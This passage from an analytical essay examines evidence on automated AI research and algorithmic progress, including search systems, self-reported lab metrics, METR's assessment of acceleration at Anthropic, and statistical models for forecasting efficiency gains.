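| ASI-Arch | Code for the attention layer | 20,000 chip-hours, 1,773 experiments | About one point on an average of tests | About 340 million parameters | A starting design, rules, and notes from about 100 papers |
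| Speedrunning benchmark | The training script | Repeated runs on eight H100 chips | Under 20% of the human speed-up without hints | 124 million parameters | The previous record and, in some trials, hints |
| Autoresearch | The training script | About two days, 700 trials | 1.12× faster training | 24 layers, after a search at 12 | The code, the score and the instructions |

AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of programs, shows some of the better ones to Google's Gemini models, and adds their revised versions to the pool if they run and score well. One revision made a key calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. DeepMind says such work took days instead of months of engineering. The new code saves money by using the chips more efficiently, but it does the same arithmetic, so its compute-equivalent gain in FLOP is zero.

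ASI-Arch targets architecture more directly. One part of the system proposes a design, another trains it, and a third analyses the results to guide the next proposal. The search began with DeltaNet, a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Liu and colleagues report that it found 106 designs that beat its baselines. They plotted the running total of these designs against compute, got a nearly straight line, and called it the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery.

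The line represents a rate of about one success per 190 chip-hours. Any search with a constant success rate, including a random one, would produce a straight line. It doesn't show that the later discoveries were larger, or that a thousand times more compute would lead to anything like the Transformer.

Choosing the best of many noisy results also inflates the gain. Suppose none of 1,773 designs is really better than the baseline, and chance typically shifts each score by 0.3 points. We would still expect the best design to look about one point better. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by retraining the best candidates at a larger scale, but their largest networks were still tiny. In tests at 1 to 3 billion parameters, Zhao, Lu and colleagues showed how often such gains fail to transfer.

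### Agents on the speedrun and nanochat

The speedrunning benchmark turns the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent gets the code behind one record and tries to reproduce the speed-up achieved by the next record. If people had cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it would have recovered half of the speed-up. Without hints, every agent recovered less than a fifth of the speed-up on average. Even with detailed descriptions of the human solution, the best agents recovered less than half.

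These results show that early-2025 models struggled to implement known ideas, let alone find new ones. They are weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger programmers. A newer model may also have been trained on the speedrun's public records, so a repeat of the test would have to rule out memorization.

Autoresearch gave a more favourable result a year later. Its agent changes the code, trains a small network for a fixed time, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Karpathy ran it on nanochat for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He then applied those to a network with twice as many layers, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

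The 20 changes averaged about 0.6 per cent each. At METR's estimate of 16 human hours per 1 per cent on the speedrun, the same total would have taken a person about 185 hours. That probably overstates the saving, because contestants had already tuned the speedrun's code more heavily than nanochat's. Karpathy said he had tuned nanochat by hand, but the agent still found a missing scaling factor in attention and poorly chosen optimizer settings, among other things.

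This is good evidence that automated tuning works. A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours, for a total speed-up of 1.22×. Nanochat had gained more than that from switching to ClimbMix alone.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

The largest experiments in automated research take place inside AI companies, which choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic, for example, gives its models code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and asks them to make the code faster. By its own account, the average speed-up rose from about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. The task has a clear score and the original code is slow, so a large speed-up shows that a model can optimise code, but not that it can invent a new way of learning.

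Anthropic also reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), "led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

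In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a similar claim, announcing that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

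OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives the success rate without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that would take four to eight. These figures are also self-reported. As Infobae notes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the rise may not come from better models.

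The rates vary widely by type of work:

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the one for environments. Agents do best at monitoring a run that someone else designed. Their low rate for environments matters because environments include the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI suggested might be a quick way to improve models.

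OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. In a company survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. In a separate question about compute, the median answer was 30 per cent. These figures show that agents save a lot of work, but not which part of the work limits progress. TechRadar reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

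### Did Anthropic's pace double?

In November 2026 many news outlets reported that outside evaluators had found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier. The claim comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on which METR's researchers spent 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they studied internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees.

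Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos without a lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Outsiders can't check those models, and METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found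 most informative.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18, and AI assistance multiplied that by 1.6. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share varies over time.

Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In May, METR (2026) warned against relying on such estimates, criticising the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey and citing its own research on how poorly people judge these effects.

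Yet a 12-fold gain in labour could be compatible with a doubled pace. Ho and Whitfill gave experiment compute a weight of two-thirds and labour a weight of one-third, and with those weights 12 times the labour raises research effort only 2.3-fold. The match may be a coincidence, since both the survey answers and the weights are rough.

The acceleration doesn't show that machines have replaced human insight, either. Anthropic staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's finding as that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He defended the redactions by saying that a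 full account of what drives the speed-up might help others go faster.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An organisation can reach such a threshold while people still choose the ideas, if everything else happens fast enough.

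### When people judge the finished research

Kirgis and colleagues tested a larger part of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results as research. When one case was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was much the same.

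This is a better test of judgement than a task with an automatic score, because the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question. But two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors who have already answered a question may favour their own approach. A fairer comparison would mix the agents' papers with human ones and hide who wrote which. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

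Even so, the result is consistent with OpenAI's internal figures. Agents can write and run experiments, but people are still better at deciding which ones are worth running and what they prove.

### Tuning, recombining and originating

The case for automated tuning is strong. Autoresearch improved code that an expert had already tuned, and most of its gains transferred to a network twice as deep. This matters for the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky because small changes account for a large part of the measured progress at a fixed scale. If most future progress also consists of 1 per cent improvements, automated search may be able to produce much of it. The search still requires enough compute for the trials, and its small-scale tests will miss changes that help only in large networks.

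There is good evidence that automated search can recombine known ideas, but its gains are smaller than the best human ones. Primer's reported factor of 3 to 4 is well below the Transformer's 77-fold advantage over the LSTM at 2017 budgets, although few of the thousands of changes people have proposed since then are worth even a factor of two. Liu and colleagues used a language model to trace where the ideas in each ASI-Arch design came from. In the 106 successful designs, it traced about 49 per cent of the ideas to the human papers, 45 per cent to the system's analysis of its earlier experiments, and 7 per cent to neither. Among all designs the last share was about 10 per cent, so the more original ideas were, if anything, less likely to succeed. People also get most of their ideas from papers and past experiments. These percentages are weak evidence, because they depend on a language model's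 judgement.

It is harder to assess whether automated search can originate ideas. AlphaEvolve has done something close to this in mathematics. Volker Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices takes 49 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. People had set the goal, and a computer could check each answer quickly and exactly. Neither is true of a new architecture, whose value may become clear only after a long training run.

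An earlier Google project, *AutoML-Zero* (Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues, 2020), tried to remove human ideas from the search space. Starting from empty programs and basic mathematical operations, its evolutionary search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. This shows that search can find an important idea that its designers didn't include as an option. However, the tasks were tiny and the idea was decades old, so the project meets the condition about the search space but not those about novelty and scale.

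The most interesting evidence from a frontier model comes from OpenAI, though it is also the least detailed. The company asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with all the ideas, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

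If these recollections are accurate, Codex has contributed to ideas that work at the largest scale, which no public search project has been shown to do. But OpenAI hasn't said what the ideas were or how much compute they saved, so nobody outside can tell whether Codex came up with something new or reproduced a technique from a paper. People are also bad at dividing credit after a long conversation. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

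There is no publicly verifiable case of a machine originating an architectural idea as important as attention. This absence is weaker evidence that machines can't do so than it would have been in 2020, because the capable systems are recent and the companies that own them have reasons to keep their best discoveries secret.

A cleaner test would be to train a language model only on text from before 2014, give it the code for a recurrent translation system, and see whether it finds attention. Attention is known to work, the original experiments took only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the model could not have read about the idea. However, there may be too little text from before 2014 to train a model as capable as current ones, and a failure would then be better evidence of the model's limits than of the limits of automated search.

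## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Most forecasts of advanced AI treat algorithmic progress as extra training compute. A forecaster multiplies expected training compute by expected algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, then looks for the year when it reaches the level that some capability seems to require.

Suppose the forecast is for when effective compute will reach a million times today's level. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, this takes about eight years with algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold a year, and five and a half years with progress of 3-fold a year. If training compute stops growing, the same two rates take 53 years and 13 years. The disputed rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters far more if training compute stops growing.

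### How three models handle algorithmic progress

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is the oldest of the three. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and assumed that better algorithms would halve that requirement every two to three years (a gain of 1.26-fold to 1.41-fold a year). This was slower than the 16-month doubling Hernandez and Brown had just published. Epoch AI notes that she was cautious partly because benchmarks may overstate progress, since developers improve most at what they can measure.

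Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Epoch AI cites Scott Alexander's argument that the original date may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. In her model, software improves at a steady pace, without jumps, even if compute stops growing.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, makes software efficiency depend on research spending. Efficiency initially grows at 70 per cent a year, compounded continuously, so it doubles each year. Growth then slows because each gain makes the next one harder, as in the Jones equation, and because efficiency approaches a ceiling, which the paper sets at 10,000 times the 2025 level in one place and 100,000 in another. If research spending stayed at its 2025 level, the default settings would give roughly an eightfold gain in five years, compared with 33-fold if the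 starting rate continued.

The ceiling is speculative. One argument for it is that language and vision models gained about four orders of magnitude after 2014 and could probably do so again. But the earlier gain is extrapolated and measured against the methods of 2014, so it is weak evidence of how much today's methods can still improve.

*GATE* includes no sudden jumps in software progress. If compute growth slows in the model, software keeps improving as long as research funding continues. *GATE* acknowledges that a single efficiency number can't show how gains vary with scale. Such a number also can't distinguish a method that reduces the compute needed for existing tasks from an architecture that makes new tasks possible but saves little compute, which is the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects.

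The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, ties software progress to compute more closely than *GATE* does. It calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments a company can run by its "research taste", which is how well its researchers, human or artificial, choose and interpret experiments. Fewer chips mean fewer experiments, so software progress slows when compute grows more slowly. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that growth in compute and human labour slows the further ahead the model projects.

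In a delayed second-quarter update in 2026, the AI Futures Project strengthened the link by assuming that a company has to train a model before it can benefit from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely and lets the project estimate the effect of policies that cut compute. In the update, the leading model gains 15 points a year on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. That is about tenfold growth in effective compute a year, using the conversion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If training compute contributes a factor of 4.1, software contributes a factor of about 2.5, though this is a rough inference that combines two groups' calibrations.

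| Model | Algorithmic progress | Sudden jumps | If compute growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 1.26× to 1.41× a year | None | Continues unchanged |
| *GATE* | 2× a year at first, then set by spending | None | Continues while research spending does |
| AI Futures | About 2.5× a year now, by inference | None | Slows, because experiments and training need compute |

The AI Futures forecasts also show how much a date depends on the design of the model. The group's earlier model put the median arrival of a "superhuman coder" in 2027 or 2028, and the December 2025 version put it in 2032. Most of the shift came from changes in how the model handled the automation of research, rather than from new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to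 mid-2028.

A simplified version has a similarly wide range. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extends current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, or between 2.2 and 6 times as efficient each year for nine years.

All these models let users vary the rate of progress, but each run follows a smooth curve, so none of them produces four years of little progress followed by a breakthrough like the Transformer.

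### A trend with random shocks

A forecaster can allow for uneven progress by adding random shocks to the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the cost of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. They work with the logarithm of cost. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + shock

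Because the shocks accumulate, a good year permanently lowers the path, and the forecast starts from the latest value. In an ordinary straight-line fit, a good year is a temporary departure, and the forecast returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift by averaging the past yearly changes, so the estimate depends only on the first and last points of the record.

With m past changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

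τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from unpredictable future shocks, and the second from estimating the drift with limited data. An error in the estimated yearly rate repeats every year, so the second term grows with the square of the horizon. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record.

To test the method, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past dates, using only the five yearly changes before each date, and compared them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Most of this discrepancy disappeared when the model allowed a fast year to make another fast year more likely. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

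The test somewhat favoured the method because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies which had shown no significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Most of the remaining technologies are chemicals, whose costs typically fell by less than 10 per cent a year.

They also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier. Applying that relationship to the speedrun's 1.6-fold a year gives shocks with a typical size of about 0.38 in natural logarithms. The central forecast for five years is then a 10.5-fold gain, with these ranges if we ignore the tendency for fast years to come together:

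| Years of past data | Share of squared error from the uncertain drift | 95% range for the five-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1.0× to 109× |
| 11 | 31% | 1.4× to 77× |
| 50 | 9% | 1.9× to 59× |

Allowing fast years to cluster widens the range in the middle row to between 0.8-fold and 140-fold. The formula gives values below 1 only because it doesn't account for the fact that nobody has to give up a method that works. At 2.8-fold a year, the rate fitted to published language models, AI would be improving faster than any of the 53 technologies, so the relationship between speed and noise might not hold.

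The AI record is also less informative than eleven clean yearly observations would be, because the published fits estimate one average rate instead of a value for each year. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the size of the shocks from other technologies, as the table does.

### Small gains plus rare transitions

Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of unusually large shocks in their data. Neural networks may be different, since two changes supplied most of the gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. A forecast can treat steady progress and large jumps separately.

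We can forecast the small gains using the speedrun's rate of 1.6-fold a year, which compounds to 10.5-fold over five years. We then add large transitions, each a tenfold gain, that arrive at random with a constant average rate. The tenfold figure is a judgement, near the low end of the estimates for the Transformer.

If k transitions occurred in the last eleven years, the expected number in the next five is 5k/11, and the chance of at least one is

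1 − e^(−5k/11)

| Transitions counted in eleven years | No transition in five years (10× total gain) | One (105×) | Two or more (1,050× or higher) | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 29% | 8% | 37% |
| 2 | 40% | 37% | 23% | 60% |
| 3 | 26% | 35% | 40% | 74% |

Counting two past transitions instead of one raises the median forecast from a 10-fold gain to a 105-fold gain. A smooth trend with the same average logarithmic growth as the two-transition case would rise 2.4-fold a year and predict an 85-fold gain. But the two-part forecast includes a 40 per cent chance that the gain is only about 10-fold, so a planner who looked only at the smooth trend would badly underestimate the chance of a slow period.

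The count of breakthroughs is the weakest part of the calculation. For 2012 to 2023, one person might count only the Transformer. Another would add Chinchilla scaling, although its gain at 2023 budgets is less than tenfold. A third would add AlexNet, which came at the start of the period, but starting the period at a famous breakthrough makes breakthroughs look more frequent than they are.

Even if people agreed on how many transitions have happened, the forecast would still span a wide range. If exactly one happened in eleven years, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.025 to 5.6 transitions per eleven years. The chance of at least one in the next five years could then be anywhere from 1 to 92 per cent.

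The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because research effort has grown enormously. If doubling the effort doubles the rate of transitions, one past transition implies a 60 per cent chance of another in five years, instead of 37 per cent. If researchers found the easiest transitions first, the chance could be lower than 37 per cent. AI agents have so far been much better at tuning than at originating ideas, so they could speed up the small gains for years before they change the rate of transitions.

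Timing matters as well, since a transition discovered in the fourth year may add little by the fifth.

### If training compute stops growing

Past technologies offer little guidance on what would happen in a halt. Moore's law in its general form is that cost falls with time, while Wright's law is that it falls with cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from the two and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. When production grows steadily, cumulative production rises along with time, so a good record for either law doesn't show what would happen to cost if production stopped. The record of algorithmic progress has the same problem, because compute grew throughout it.

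We can still work out which parts of the forecast are at risk. The table leaves out new transitions. The lower figures in the right-hand column assume that small gains come half as fast, on a log scale, when compute is constant. Davidson once suggested that progress as a whole might slow by that much under the same condition.

| Change over five years | Compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Compute stays constant |
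|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,160× | 1× |
| New small gains over today's methods | 10.5× | 3.2× to 10.5× |
| Effective compute, measured against today's methods | 12,000× | 3.2× to 10.5× |
| Extra gain over the LSTM from running old discoveries at larger scale | 11.5× | 1× |
| Effective compute, measured against the LSTM | 140,000× | 3.2× to 10.5× |

The factor of 11.5 is five years of compounding at 63 per cent a year, the rate at which a mixture-of-experts Transformer pulls ahead of an LSTM as both grow. This widening gap does not improve the newer model's own performance, so a forecaster who applies a growth rate measured against the LSTM to a scaling law for today's models overestimates their effective compute by that factor after five years.

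New transitions whose gains grow with scale would help less, and researchers might find fewer of them. If the rate of discovery halved, the chance of finding at least one in five years would fall from 60 per cent to 37 per cent.

A halt might not reduce research, though. Companies could move chips from the largest training runs to experiments and look harder for methods that suit a fixed budget.

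### Three expectations and how they could fail

Ilya Sutskever expects such a shift towards research even if compute keeps growing. He co-wrote the AlexNet paper, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, he called roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 a new "age of research". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

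He expects less from existing methods and more from transitions, the two parts of the forecast. His dates fit the Transformer, which appeared in his first age of research. But he would not say what he thinks is missing, so nobody can yet judge his reasons. He also runs a company whose prospects depend on research mattering more than scale.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes predicts that a different paradigm will eventually replace large language models. It would not rely on training data for its capabilities and would need very little compute to reach human-level general intelligence. Researchers could therefore test ideas much faster than they can now.

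Byrnes connects this to an older argument about efficiency. Some people think that once researchers seriously work on a machine learning problem, they soon get close to the best efficiency that the available data and hardware allow. Others think that efficiency can still improve by orders of magnitude, through thousands of person-years of work. Byrnes leans towards the first view, partly because of his low estimate of the gains in learning algorithms since the Transformer. If a new paradigm also became efficient quickly, people would not have a long period of gradual improvement as a warning, and the transition to superintelligence could be sudden.

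Byrnes calls the history of language models weak evidence for this, and other cases are evidence against it. Image recognition kept getting more efficient for seven years after AlexNet, and the nanoGPT speedrun produced large efficiency gains in a design that researchers had already studied for years.

Forecasters who extrapolate trends expect neither a pause nor a complete break. Kokotajlo argues that for ten years critics have announced limits that the field then overcame, though he takes two proposed limits seriously, learning continually after training and learning from little data. The AI Futures Project found that progress has run at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed its earlier scenario predicted. Three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, based on time horizons, revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers, produce similar dates. However, all three depend on the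 same projection of effective compute, so they could agree even if that projection is wrong.

One new architecture in the next few years would not settle the disagreement. It would please Sutskever, and it could also keep the capabilities index on its existing trend. These observations would be more informative:

| Expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The trend continues | The best models gain much less than 15 index points a year for several years, although compute and research spending grow as forecasters assumed |
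| A new age of research (Sutskever) | Companies use much the same methods with 100 times the compute of 2025, a level that growth of 4.1-fold a year would reach by early 2029, and the results transform what AI can do |
| A new paradigm that needs little compute (Byrnes) | Language models match the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work without a new paradigm, or a new paradigm arrives but takes many years and very large training runs to become efficient |
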